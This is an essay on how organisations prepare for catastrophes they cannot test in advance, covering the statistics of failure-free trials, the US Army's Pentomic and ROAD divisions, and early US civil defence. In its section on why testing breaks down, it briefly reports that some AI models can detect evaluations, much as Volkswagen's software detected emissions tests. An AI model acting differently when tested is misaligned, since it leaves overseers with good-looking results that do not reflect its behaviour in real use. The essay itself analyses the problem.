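# How organisations restructure safety practice for hazards they cannot test in advance

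## Why some hazards cannot be tested, and what an organisation loses without the test

An untestable hazard is a possible catastrophe that nobody can test in full before it happens. Examples include a general nuclear war, the meltdown of a working reactor and an epidemic of a virus that has not yet reached humans. Armies, civil-defence agencies, weapons laboratories, reactor operators and health ministries have had to prepare for such hazards, and in the 2020s companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) joined them.

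An organisation can prepare for a hazard it cannot test by changing its structure, doctrine or procedure. Structure is how it divides into units, who reports to whom, and who may decide. At a nuclear power station, this includes the rule that the safety chief answers to head office and not to the plant manager. Doctrine is the organisation's stated account of how it will act and why that should work, such as the claim that several barriers stand between the fuel and the public, so that one breach does little harm. Procedure is the written steps that staff follow in a given situation, such as the checklist for a stopped coolant pump. An organisation may change one without the others, as when a company publishes a new doctrine but leaves the old checklists in the control room. The US Army changed all three together in the 1950s, when it reorganised its divisions to fight on an atomic battlefield,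 which no army had done before.

### The ordinary safety loop

Most organisations become safer by repeating a cycle. They operate, something fails on a small scale, somebody investigates, and they correct the design or the rules. Suppose an airline crew throws the wrong switch, lands safely and files a report. Investigators find that two switches look alike, and the manufacturer moves one of them. Thousands of later flights then show whether the move helped or whether pilots now hit something else.

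That last stage is easy to overlook because by then everyone regards the problem as solved. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. They also cite evidence from some large programs that, after a long enough history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to lower reliability as to raise it. They were writing about software, but a reorganisation is also a repair, and its side effects are probably harder to spot than those of a patch.

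Engineers need trial and error even when they understand the physics, as the German nuclear physicist Wolf Häfele explained in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), when his field was under public attack. The laws of nature are general, and to apply them to one machine an engineer also needs to know the exact state of that machine and its surroundings, such as the flaw in a weld or the temperature of a pipe. Nobody can measure all of it, so engineers have traditionally made up the difference by trial and error, much as scientists go back and forth between hypothesis and experiment. Häfele argued that they must not do this with reactor accidents, because the consequences of an error reach too far.

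### Five ways the loop breaks

A hazard is most clearly untestable when the test would itself be the catastrophe. A government could fully test its plans for nuclear war only by fighting one. It can rehearse the alert, the radio traffic and the evacuation of a district, but not the exchange of weapons. If it did fight the war, it could not count on a later chance to apply what it learned.

Sometimes a test is feasible, and has even been done before, but law or policy forbids it. The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices when it began a moratorium on such tests in 1992. Its laboratories then had to vouch for ageing warheads by other means, though they could still use the results of earlier tests.

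Other events, such as reactor core melts, have happened too rarely for anyone to work out their rate by counting them. In 1975 Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study tried to estimate the rate of core melts with probabilistic risk assessment. This method lists the chains of pump, valve and operator failures that could end in disaster, then calculates each chain's probability from those of its links, many of which engineers can measure. Rasmussen's median estimate for a light-water reactor, the most common commercial type, was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The core at Three Mile Island melted after only about 700 reactor-years, as Alvin Weinberg recounts in his essay *Science and Its Limits*. If Rasmussen's estimate was right, the chance of a melt that early was about 3.5%. The accident casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it, because unlikely events do happen and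 the plant differed from the ones he had analysed. Weinberg was more worried that nobody can be certain of having listed every chain of failures.

A hazard may also be untestable because it does not exist yet. An AI developer that writes rules this year for a model it will train next year cannot test that model. It can test its current model, but it must then judge how far the results apply to the next one. Engineers make the same kind of judgement whenever they trust a new design because older ones did well. However, Littlewood and Strigini found that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and so could not say how far an old product's record applies to a new one.

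Finally, the thing under test may behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut emissions while it ran, and some AI models can now detect evaluations. This is more misleading than a lack of data, because organisations can easily run many trials and get good results that do not reflect behaviour in real use. One hazard can also break the loop in several of these ways at once. For example, next year's AI model does not exist yet, and once it does, it may detect the test.

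### How much a clean record proves

Even when an organisation can run many trials and nothing goes wrong, simple algebra shows that the results give little assurance that the system is safe.

Let p be the unknown chance of failure in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent of one another. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that a clean run still leaves plausible. By the usual convention, that is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

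(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So p is about 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The last column of the table is based on one trial a day.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 3 years |
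| 30,000 | 0.01% | 82 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,200 years |

A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but no stronger claim. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

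Doctors know the same formula as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of an operation with no complications. A series of 60 patients without a death is compatible with a death rate as high as 5%. Drug regulators use the formula to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. The formula gives an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero. A record with no events does not show how far below, and for a catastrophe people want to know whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

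### The software papers of 1993

Two papers of 1993 applied this arithmetic to computers that control aircraft and reactors, and the result became well known. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines the sort of requirement that aircraft designers had adopted, a probability of failure of one in a billion (10^-9) for a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. They calculated that a laboratory testing one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies the wait is still 114 years, and such systems cost so much that a tester can rarely afford more than ten.

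The size and service life of aircraft fleets justify the requirement. If a critical system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on an experimental program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

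Another hope is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. That figure depends on independence, and testing can fail to reveal that the versions are not independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the real rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent when the system failed hundreds of times more often than they believed. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, versions failed together far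 more often than independence allows.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. An observer can end up more confident than that only by starting more confident. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must in effect have believed it before the test began. A development method that has always worked might justify that belief, but they calculated that after n successes in n attempts, again starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five attempts, the sixth has a one in seven chance of failing.

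The result has exceptions. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. Faster computers have since made such testing feasible for more systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated runs have become feasible, but argue that one must then ask whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also complain that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, often one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had set none. How much one can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and for some requirements engineers cannot collect enough evidence before use.

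Counting trials also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for AI systems by having the tester sort cases into classes and re-weight the results by how often each class should occur in operation. For an untestable hazard, that frequency is usually unknown. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for deciding when an AI system is ready for release. It needs one function that detects whether an output contains a failure and another that determines whether the failure is of a kind not seen before, and both have to work before counting starts.

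### What goes missing

Without the test, an organisation loses both a means of finding mistakes while they are small and a way to settle arguments. Häfele thought that public debate about reactor safety seemed unreal because neither side could prove the other wrong, and he coined the word "hypotheticality" for this condition. The same thing happens inside organisations. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations with few events to learn from must balance the need to agree on what an event meant against the need to interpret it correctly. Agreement is easier to reach, and members can mistake it for learning.

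Reactor engineers could not try out the accident, so they tested the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately and reasoned from the parts to the whole. Each of these is a substitute test, meaning a partial trial, model or exercise used in place of the full one. Häfele saw that tests of parts depend on assumptions about how the parts interact, which may be wrong. He also saw that testing the entire plant avoids these assumptions but is expensive and shows only that one device worked at one place and time.

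The difficulty is greater for an organisation that wants to change. Suppose its present arrangement would lead to a catastrophe once in 1,000 years on average, and a proposed new one would halve that rate. The chance of going fifty years without a catastrophe is 95% under the old arrangement and 97.5% under the new, so managers would learn almost nothing from fifty such years about whether they had been right to reorganise. In place of the missing test, they would need some other evidence that the new arrangement is better.

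## The US Army's divisions for an atomic battlefield, 1954 to 1964

Between 1956 and 1964 the US Army twice restructured its infantry divisions while preparing for nuclear war, which nobody had fought on a battlefield. A division is a formation of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers with its own artillery, engineers and supply troops, able to fight for some time on its own. The Army first replaced the triangular division, which it had used in the Second World War and in Korea, with the Pentomic division, designed for nuclear battle. It had tried out parts of the Pentomic design beforehand, and the trials had seemed to go well. Within six years it was replacing the Pentomic division with a third type, known as ROAD, which looked a lot like the triangular division.

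### The triangular division and the bomb

The Army adopted the triangular division in 1939, after field trials in Texas. It was called triangular because its units were grouped in threes, with three infantry regiments in a division, three battalions in a regiment, and three rifle companies in a battalion, plus a heavy weapons company. At each level a commander could send two units forward and keep the third in reserve, either to finish off a beaten enemy or to stop a counterattack. After 1945 the Army added tanks and guns that divisions had been borrowing from higher headquarters. By 1948 a division at full strength had 18,804 men, according to the Combat Studies Institute's *Sixty Years of Reorganizing for Combat* (1999), a review by historians at the Army's staff college.

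The Army's existing way of fighting relied on massing troops. To break through a defended line, a commander gathered his units opposite one stretch of it, and to hold a line he dug them in along it with a reserve close behind. Smith (1994), in *Pentomic Doctrine*, explains that either arrangement offered a good target, because one well-placed atomic weapon could destroy a dug-in battalion in seconds. According to Williams (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army*, planners feared that an enemy would stop an American advance with one such weapon and hit the waiting reserve with another. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic device in 1949 and would probably have deliverable weapons by 1954.

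The Army planned to spread its units so thinly that none was worth a bomb, and to bring them together only to attack. *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the paratroop generals who led the Army in the 1950s, reports that these generals expected Soviet commanders to be selective about where they used such expensive weapons. The plan depended on that guess, because if the Soviets had bombs to spare, they might use one even on a small unit. The Army could not find out whether the guess was right by holding exercises on American soil.

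### Five battle groups

The first version of the new division came from a study that the Army War College began in 1954. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, it had only 8,600 men, and nearly all of it could travel by air. It had no tanks, anti-aircraft guns, engineers or reconnaissance units. Officers of the armour, artillery and engineer branches objected, and the staff college doubted that such a light division had enough mass for combat.

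General Maxwell Taylor, the Army Chief of Staff, announced a larger version in October 1956. It was called the "pentomic" division, from "penta", the Greek for five, and "atomic", and was designed with five battle groups of five companies each. A battle group was smaller than a regiment and larger than a battalion. It replaced both, so orders went straight from the division to the battle group and then to the company. Kedzior (2000), in *Evolution and Endurance*, a history of the division written for the research institute RAND, puts a battle group's early strength at 1,427. The planners wanted it large enough to fight alone but small enough that losing one would be acceptable. Kedzior also notes that battle groups had only four rifle companies until 1959.

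In defence, the commander would put two battle groups in front, two behind and one in reserve, across 20 to 25 kilometres. Smith found that doctrine allowed gaps of six to nine kilometres between units, too wide for them to support one another with fire. The enemy would push into these gaps and bunch up, and the division would then strike with its own atomic weapons. In attack, the division would first use atomic weapons to open a gap in the enemy's line. Its battle groups would gather, drive through the gap and scatter again before the enemy could retaliate with atomic weapons.

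The Army also made the division smaller. The Combat Studies Institute gives a cut from 17,700 men to 14,000, and Smith also gives 14,000 for the new division. Kedzior gives about 13,500 for an infantry division and 11,500 for an airborne one. The sources differ more on the starting size. A cut to 14,000 is about a fifth if the division started at 17,700, but over a quarter if it started at the 18,804 authorised in 1948. Planners said the men would come from staffs and supply units, so the number of riflemen would not change. A commander would therefore have to direct more units over a much larger area with fewer staff officers, and the planners counted on better radios to make this possible.

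Much of this came from the Second World War, when Taylor and Major General James Gavin both commanded paratroopers. Their troops often landed scattered, cut off from headquarters and short of artillery. *The Airborne Mafia* argues that the generals turned those conditions into a model for the whole Army. It was a sensible precedent, and perhaps the best available. But good troops had learned to survive being scattered by accident, and none of them had faced atomic weapons.

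### What each trial could show

Gavin ran the earliest trials while he commanded VII Corps in Germany, in 1954 according to the Combat Studies Institute and in 1953 according to *The Airborne Mafia*. He moved real units across imaginary atomic battlefields and concluded that the existing divisions were unsuitable and that the Army needed battle groups that were each "capable of sustained combat on its own". Exercises like these can show how long scattered units take to find each other and how far orders lag behind events. They are therefore fair evidence that the old division was too clumsy for the war Gavin imagined, but weaker evidence that any particular new design would work.

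Gavin expected a division to hold a front twice as long as the 10 to 15 miles of the Second World War, with much greater depth. According to *The Airborne Mafia*, he thought that this would take more men. The Army's Pentomic design kept his dispersed battle groups but cut the manpower.

In 1954 the Army also ran trials with the 1st Armored Division at Fort Hood, Texas, and the 47th Infantry Division at Fort Benning, Georgia. These trials bore more directly on command than any of the others, and seemed to show that with improved communications a division commander could control five units instead of three. That turned out to be wrong, partly because the trials dealt with the five main fighting units, whereas a Pentomic commander in service also had artillery, tanks, engineers and other units reporting to him.

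Kedzior describes a further weakness in two 1955 exercises, Follow Me and Blue Bolt, which tested an early form of the atomic division. Commanders could use only the nuclear strikes written into the script, so the exercises could not show how a strike at an unexpected time or place would affect a plan under way. The exercises also could not put the radios under realistic strain, although the whole design depended on them. Smith notes that a nuclear explosion sends out electromagnetic pulses that can instantly destroy electronic equipment.

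Exercise Sage Brush was far larger, with more than 100,000 troops manoeuvring across Louisiana from 31 October to 15 December 1955. The Army used it to compare ways of fighting with atomic weapons. Observers watched how many subordinate units each commander was handling, because the planners wanted to know the most he could control. The exercise strengthened the Army's belief that mobility was vital.

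However, the umpires did not count casualties from fallout, so commanders used their notional atomic weapons freely. The omission made the weapons seem safer to use near one's own troops than they were, and made it seem easier to advance through an area that had just been hit. The umpires of Carte Blanche, an exercise in Germany that June, did estimate deaths, and reached two million before counting deaths from radiation. The German results suggested that a limited atomic war might leave little to defend, but a commander who had seen only the Louisiana results could reasonably have thought that the Army was learning to win one.

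Unlike these exercises, Desert Rock VI, held in Nevada in 1955, used a real bomb. The Army placed an armoured force 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton explosion, about twice the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The blast disabled no vehicles or soldiers, and the crews were firing their weapons within 30 seconds. The Army took this as preliminary proof that a Pentomic battle group could survive on a nuclear battlefield.

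*The Airborne Mafia* reports that the crews waited with their hatches shut and their vehicles facing away from the bomb. Afterwards they advanced in good order towards the point of the explosion, but turned aside 900 metres short of it when their meters showed dangerous radiation. The test showed that forewarned crews inside armour could withstand a blast of that size at that distance and carry on. But radiation kept them from driving straight through the point of explosion, as Army doctrine then allowed, even on a calm day without enemy fire.

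Desert Rock VI provided less evidence about the battle group. According to Kedzior, only infantry and airborne divisions took the Pentomic form, and an infantry division had enough armoured carriers and large trucks to move one battle group at a time. Most of its soldiers would have been on foot or in foxholes when a bomb exploded. The Army did have some evidence about men outside vehicles. Byler (2020), in *The Pentomic Transition*, describes eight volunteers who sat in trenches 2,000 metres from a 51.5-kiloton bomb in 1953 and withstood the blast, though he thinks it probably harmed their health in the long run. But Desert Rock VI tested survival, not command or supply. A battle group could lose nobody to blast and still be useless because its colonel could not reach his companies or because it had run out of ammunition.

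Supply should have worried the planners more. A review of land warfare that Gavin led for the previous Chief of Staff, General Matthew Ridgway, had concluded that the key to atomic warfare would be keeping encircled units alive and fighting for long periods. Ordinary supply lines would give the enemy depots, ports and road junctions to bomb, so the planners turned to supply by air. But an airstrip inside a battle group's position would also be a good target, and transport planes would have to fly past anti-aircraft missiles to drop their loads. *The Airborne Mafia* concludes that the Army abandoned the design without solving this problem.

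### The divisions in service

The Army's infantry and airborne divisions had the Pentomic structure from 1957 to 1963, according to Army Times. When the Soviet Union threatened to cut off West Berlin in 1961, President Kennedy reinforced the five American divisions in Europe without changing their structure, and the Pentomic infantry among them would have fought in it if war had come that year. The Combat Studies Institute therefore seems to mean only that no Pentomic division was ever sent to war when it states that the design was "never made operational or tested in combat". Taken literally, "never made operational" is wrong, and the Institute itself describes the difficulties of officers who commanded such divisions. It also says that the government never paid for the artillery, radios and aircraft that would have made the design viable. The Army therefore used the new structure for about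 six years without most of that equipment.

The divisions' years in service were their longest trial, and they went badly. Up to sixteen different units reported to a division commander, and their messages and business swamped him. One level down, a colonel with a small staff had to coordinate five rifle companies, a mortar battery, a tank company, supporting artillery and a reconnaissance platoon. Battalion headquarters would once have shared this work, and the radios could not make up for the missing staffs. David Hackworth, an infantry officer who later wrote a memoir of his service, said a colonel had nine or more manoeuvre elements to control, which he thought was well beyond most colonels of the day.

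The division was also weak in conventional firepower. The first plans gave each battle group only mortars in direct support. When these proved inadequate, the Army added artillery battalions, but it could not field as many guns as the revised plan required. Nuclear weapons were meant to make up the difference, but Williams points out that only the division commander or his superiors could authorise their use. Without that authorisation, the Pentomic division would have fought with less firepower than the division it had replaced. General Paul Freeman, who had headed the command responsible for Army forces in the continental United States, later said that he shuddered whenever he thought of the Pentomic division, adding, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it."

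The Army reorganised its divisions faster than it revised its doctrine. The 1954 edition of its main manual, *Operations*, mentioned atomic warfare 71 times but said that atomic weapons did not change the doctrine for using firepower. The staff college submitted a draft of a new edition in 1958, but the headquarters in charge returned it for complete revision. Officers who wanted to know how a Pentomic division should fight had to read professional journals and generals' speeches. Williams and *The Airborne Mafia* both say that the Army never codified its atomic doctrine. Byler's account qualifies this, since the Army amended the manual in 1956 and 1958 and rewrote it in 1962, with about three times as many references to nuclear weapons. By then, the Army was already forming the first divisions of the type that followed the Pentomic division.

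The unofficial doctrine often assumed equipment that did not exist. One general wrote of units moving inside a "protective skin" that would guard them against blast and radiation. A colonel complained in *Military Review*, the staff college's journal, that it was extremely dangerous to rely on words without the practical ability to back them up.

Since few officers below division level trained in nuclear tactics, the battle groups practised mostly for conventional war and expected to adjust if nuclear weapons were used. *The Airborne Mafia* claims almost the opposite, that units were never well prepared for anything except nuclear war. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about training and the second about equipment, because the Army was buying missiles while its soldiers practised for conventional war. Kedzior thinks that no training could have solved the problem. An atomic force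 needs small, fast units that find targets and drive the enemy into them, while a conventional force needs units that can take and hold ground. In his judgement, the Pentomic division could do neither.

Most of these faults had nothing to do with atomic explosions. The Army could have kept a complete Pentomic division in the field for some months before converting the rest, to find out whether one colonel could run nine units by radio and whether a division had enough trucks. No trial could have settled how the enemy would use his weapons or how soldiers would behave after the first real strike. Some wargames did address whether a limited atomic war could stay limited. Williams reports that in those games any use of a battlefield atomic weapon soon led to the exchange of large numbers of them, and dispersing a division well would have been little help then.

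### A division that would also protect the budget

The change was motivated by money as well as the threat. President Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied on massive nuclear retaliation by the Air Force, which he saw as a cheaper way to deter the Soviet Union than a large army. According to Kedzior, the Army's budget fell from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion in 1961, and its divisions from 20 to 14. Part of that fall followed the end of the Korean War, but by 1957 the Army received only 22% of defence spending, less than half the Air Force's share. Gavin later said that the Army had to show that it could live with nuclear weapons or "simply go out of business."

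Taylor recalled that the Secretary of Defense had wanted the Army to ask for "newfangled" items with public appeal instead of ordinary soldiers' kit. In fiscal year 1957 the Army spent more than 43% of its research and development money on missiles and atomic weapons, and 4.5% on vehicles. Williams adds that much of the new equipment had long been on the Army's wish list, and the Pentomic division gave it a reason to ask again. Kedzior thinks Taylor wanted lean divisions partly to attract money and partly so that he could keep more of them and fill them out in a war.

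The generals probably believed in what they were doing. Byler argues that Ridgway and Taylor objected to massive retaliation on its merits, because it left the country with no credible response to a small war, and Kennedy later built his own policy on a similar objection. The Soviet bomb was also a real threat. For a while, preparing for war and defending the Army's budget called for the same actions, but the two motives conflicted over how much evidence to gather first. A general who only wanted to win the next war had every reason to wait for a full trial, but one who also had to defend next year's budget needed a plan to announce, and that plan could reassure the people paying for it even if it did not work as written. Kedzior describes rushed designs and incomplete wargaming throughout the Pentomic division's development, which is roughly what one would expect if the Army was in a hurry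 to show that it was changing.

Even as a budgeting measure, the plan had doubtful results. The Modern War Institute gives an Army budget of $7.5 billion for 1957. If that figure is comparable with Kedzior's for 1961, the budget recovered a little under the new structure but stayed far below its 1953 level. The smaller division was not obviously cheaper either. Williams puts its cost per soldier about 35% higher than the triangular division's. At that rate, 14,000 Pentomic soldiers cost as much as 18,900 triangular ones, about the strength of the old division.

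### ROAD

In December 1960 the Army's Vice Chief of Staff ordered a study that produced the Reorganization Objective Army Division, or ROAD. The President approved it in May 1961. The Army designed it first for conventional war, with the ability to convert to nuclear war, which reversed the Pentomic priorities. It brought back the battalion and the level of command above it. A ROAD division had three brigade headquarters with no permanent troops of their own, and the division commander attached battalions to each as the task required. Armoured divisions had worked in much the same way in the Second World War. ROAD also put all supply and technical support under a single commander for the first time.

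| | Triangular (1948) | Pentomic (1957) | ROAD (1962) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fighting units | 3 regiments of 3 battalions | 5 battle groups of 4, later 5, rifle companies | 3 brigade headquarters sharing 10 or 11 battalions |
| Infantry division strength | 18,804 | 13,500 to 14,000 | about 15,000 |
| War it was built for | Conventional | Nuclear, with conventional as a second role | Conventional, convertible to nuclear |

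The Army tried the design on two new divisions, the 1st Armored and 5th Infantry, before reorganizing the others. It activated both in February 1962. The 1st Armored trained at Fort Hood from March to August, first as individuals, then in small units with live ammunition, and finally as a whole division. Evaluators assessed every type of unit, from tank battalions to the military police company, using detailed questionnaires that the Armor School had drawn up.

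The evaluators found many problems with the new division. It had only 66% of its warrant officers, who included most of its pilots. Its battalion radios had too short a range and did not always work with those of other units, and the headquarters radio needed a 45-foot antenna that any enemy could see. The division's commander, Major General Ralph Haines, also warned that borrowing between units had masked equipment shortages while they took turns to exercise, and that the shortages would appear once they all exercised together. The Army had mostly learned of such problems in the Pentomic division after converting to it. On the whole, Haines and the evaluators judged the new division better than the old one. The rest of the Army converted between January 1963 and May 1964.

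The trials suited the division because soldiers could practise ROAD's main task, conventional war. An exercise leaves out fear, death and a real enemy, but it includes the radios, the trucks and the chain of command. The Army learned little more at Fort Hood in 1962 about ROAD's ability to fight a nuclear war than it had known in 1955. However, nuclear combat, which it could not test, was no longer central to the division's design.

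Reorganising also carried a risk, because a division is not ready to fight while it is being reorganised. The Berlin crisis had already delayed the start of the conversion to ROAD. In October 1962, a few months after completing its training, the 1st Armored was part of the force assembled to invade Cuba. The Combat Studies Institute concluded that a unit cannot reorganise and stay ready to deploy at the same time, and it treats the two-year delay before the general conversion as one reason ROAD went smoothly.

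### Why ROAD lasted

ROAD remained the Army's standard division until 1983, and the Army fought the Vietnam War with it. The simplest explanation is that it was a better design. Interchangeable battalions let a commander build the force he needed, and the restored brigades reduced the number of units he had to direct himself. The Modern War Institute notes that a ROAD division had more battalions than a Pentomic division had battle groups, which should also have made it harder to destroy with atomic weapons.

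But ROAD was also familiar. The Institute's historians trace it to the armoured division of 1943. Many senior officers of 1962 had served in such a division or seen one at work, so they already knew how to run it. On this reading, the trials went well because the Army had tested all but the details of the structure in the Second World War.

Kennedy's policy of Flexible Response also helped ROAD. It called for an army that could fight at any level, from guerrilla war upwards, so the Army did not have to justify ROAD by proving that soldiers still mattered in the atomic age. The Army also had more money, as its budget rose by $12 billion between 1961 and 1963. The Combat Studies Institute says that 31,000 additional authorised troops made the two new divisions possible, while the Modern War Institute says that the planned increase never happened, which left divisions in the United States short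 of men. The accounts may differ partly because the Army had authority for soldiers it had not yet recruited.

All of these changed at once, so comparing Pentomic with ROAD cannot separate their effects. The Korean War allows a cleaner comparison because the Army fought there with the same divisional design, first understrength and then at full strength. In 1950 nine of the Army's ten divisions were at 55 to 80% of their full strength, and their regiments had two battalions instead of three. This meant a commander could not both keep a reserve and put his full strength in the line. The 24th Infantry Division, the first of the nine to reach Korea, suffered a series of defeats. Once the Army had filled its divisions in Korea to the 1948 standard, the same structure proved more than adequate.

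So a familiar and sound design can fail for lack of men and equipment, and some of ROAD's success must be due to its budget. It is less clear whether more money would have saved the Pentomic division. Money could have bought guns, trucks and transport aircraft, but in 1957 nobody knew how to build the radios the division needed, and the conflict that Kedzior sees between the two kinds of war would have remained.

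The Army designed ROAD mainly to fight Soviet forces in Europe, with guerrillas as a further possibility, so Vietnam hardly tested it for its main purpose. Kedzior thinks such large, heavy divisions were ill suited to Vietnam, where most fights involved a company or less, but he does not blame them for the defeat.

### Twelve reorganisations compared

The Combat Studies Institute compared twelve reorganisations of the American division between 1939 and 1997, at the request of commanders who were about to attempt another, and sorted them by purpose. It found that reorganisations designed for a specific opponent on a known battlefield, such as ROAD, did best. Those that started from a new technology were more speculative. Those meant to save men, money or transport risked producing a division that the Army could deploy but that could not fight.

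The Institute studied only twelve cases and worked mainly from secondary sources. Most of the twelve never met the enemy for which the Army had built them, so the Institute had to judge success largely by whether the Army accepted a structure and kept it. Its finding about known opponents also needs some care. The Institute attributes the Pentomic division to technology, but that division faced the same Soviet army as ROAD. The planners of 1956 knew their opponent but did not know what the battlefield would be like. An organisation facing a hazard it cannot test has the same problem, so advice to prepare for familiar conditions is of little use to it.

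The Institute's advice on trials is easier to apply. It recommends testing a new structure on a unit that already has its basic skills, so that a poor result reflects on the structure and not on the soldiers. ROAD did not follow this, but its new divisions had months to train step by step. The Army should change few things at a time. When a trial combines new equipment, new doctrine and new leaders, nobody can tell which caused the result. People outside the unit should run the trial. In the 1980s an experimental division at the Army's High Technology Test Bed planned and conducted its own tests, and few outside it believed the results. The Chief of Staff who had set it up had bypassed the usual channels, and when he retired the project lost its only backer.

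Perhaps the most useful pattern is that, in every case but one, the reorganised unit needed more men or equipment than the plan gave it. After divisions went into battle, the Army nearly always added to them and seldom took anything away. The Institute infers that designers underestimate what combat demands. If the error is that regular, planners can allow for it without a test by giving a new structure more resources than they expect it to need. The Pentomic planners had cut the division's manpower by a fifth or more when they knew least about the war it would fight.

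### Dispersion against drones

Johnathan Moore, a former official of the British Ministry of Defence, revived the Pentomic idea in 2025, when he asked in Armor, a US Army magazine, whether something like it might suit a battlefield full of drones. In Ukraine both sides have learned to move in groups as small as four to six soldiers, because anything larger attracts an attack. This keeps soldiers alive but prevents either side from gathering enough of them to break through, and the war has become one of attrition. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, similarly argues that cheap drones challenge the old principle of concentrating force.

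Moore would build the new formation from companies instead of battle groups. The companies would hide in villages, woods and rough ground, cover the gaps between them with precision fire, and come together only to attack. He believes communications have improved enough for commanders to control such units, and that small drones give even the smallest unit its own reconnaissance. He adds that the change would be cheap because it involves structure, training and attitude.

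His case is better founded than the case for the Pentomic division in at least one respect, because armies can watch drones at work every day in Ukraine, whereas no one in 1956 had seen two armies use atomic weapons against each other. The Institute's twelve cases give reason to be wary of the claim that the change would be cheap. Army Times also raises a problem that better radios do not solve, which is that scattered units need junior leaders who can act on their own, and these leaders are the first to be killed in a long war. The German army of 1944 had lost so many experienced officers and sergeants that its tactics became rigid, and Army Times reports that heavy casualties have pushed Ukrainian commanders back towards the Soviet methods they first learned.

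## US civil defence and plans that could not be checked

The officials who ran US civil defence, the protection of civilians from enemy attack, could not test their plans the way an army can test a new division's radios in the field, because nobody could bomb a city or empty one for practice. Between 1950 and 1979 the government put five agencies in charge, one after another, ending with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The government's main advice to the public changed from shelter to evacuation, back to shelter, and then to evacuation again.

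### From shelter to evacuation

The planners started with some evidence. In 1946 American investigators reported that a few hundred people in tunnel shelters at Nagasaki had survived, even close to the explosion. The investigators advised the United States to prepare both shelters and evacuations, according to *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), a House Committee on Government Operations report by legislators who had campaigned for shelters for five years.

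President Truman did little about civil defence until the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began in 1950. That December he set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA). It asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to start a national shelter programme, and got $31.75 million. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), a history written at FEMA, gives several reasons for the cut. By March 1951 the fear of a wider war had eased, and the congressional spending committees thought civil defence was mainly a job for the states. The agency's officials also could not say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save. One explained that they had chosen the sum as a good first start. The agency asked for the same $250 million in each of the next two years, without success.

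Its head, Millard Caldwell, had meanwhile given up on deep public shelters. He told Congress that they would take too long to build and use too much steel and concrete, and that people would not have time to reach them. He proposed finding and strengthening existing basements instead.

President Eisenhower took office in 1953 and agreed with Congress that the states should carry most of the burden of civil defence. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon that year, and the US government released some information about the effects of its own hydrogen explosion of 1952. Val Peterson, the new head of the FCDA, concluded that such bombs would turn public shelters in large cities into "deathtraps". He wrote in 1954 that the alternatives were "to dig, die, or get out", and he chose evacuation. That needed perhaps four to six hours of warning, but Peterson could count on only about fifteen minutes.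 He argued that it was prudent to start planning before the warning system improved.

### Four years to accept fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion spread radioactive dust, or fallout, over more than 7,000 square miles. Families who evacuated a city could now die from it on the road or in the countryside, so they needed shelter wherever they went. The Atomic Energy Commission made no official announcement about the fallout until February 1955.

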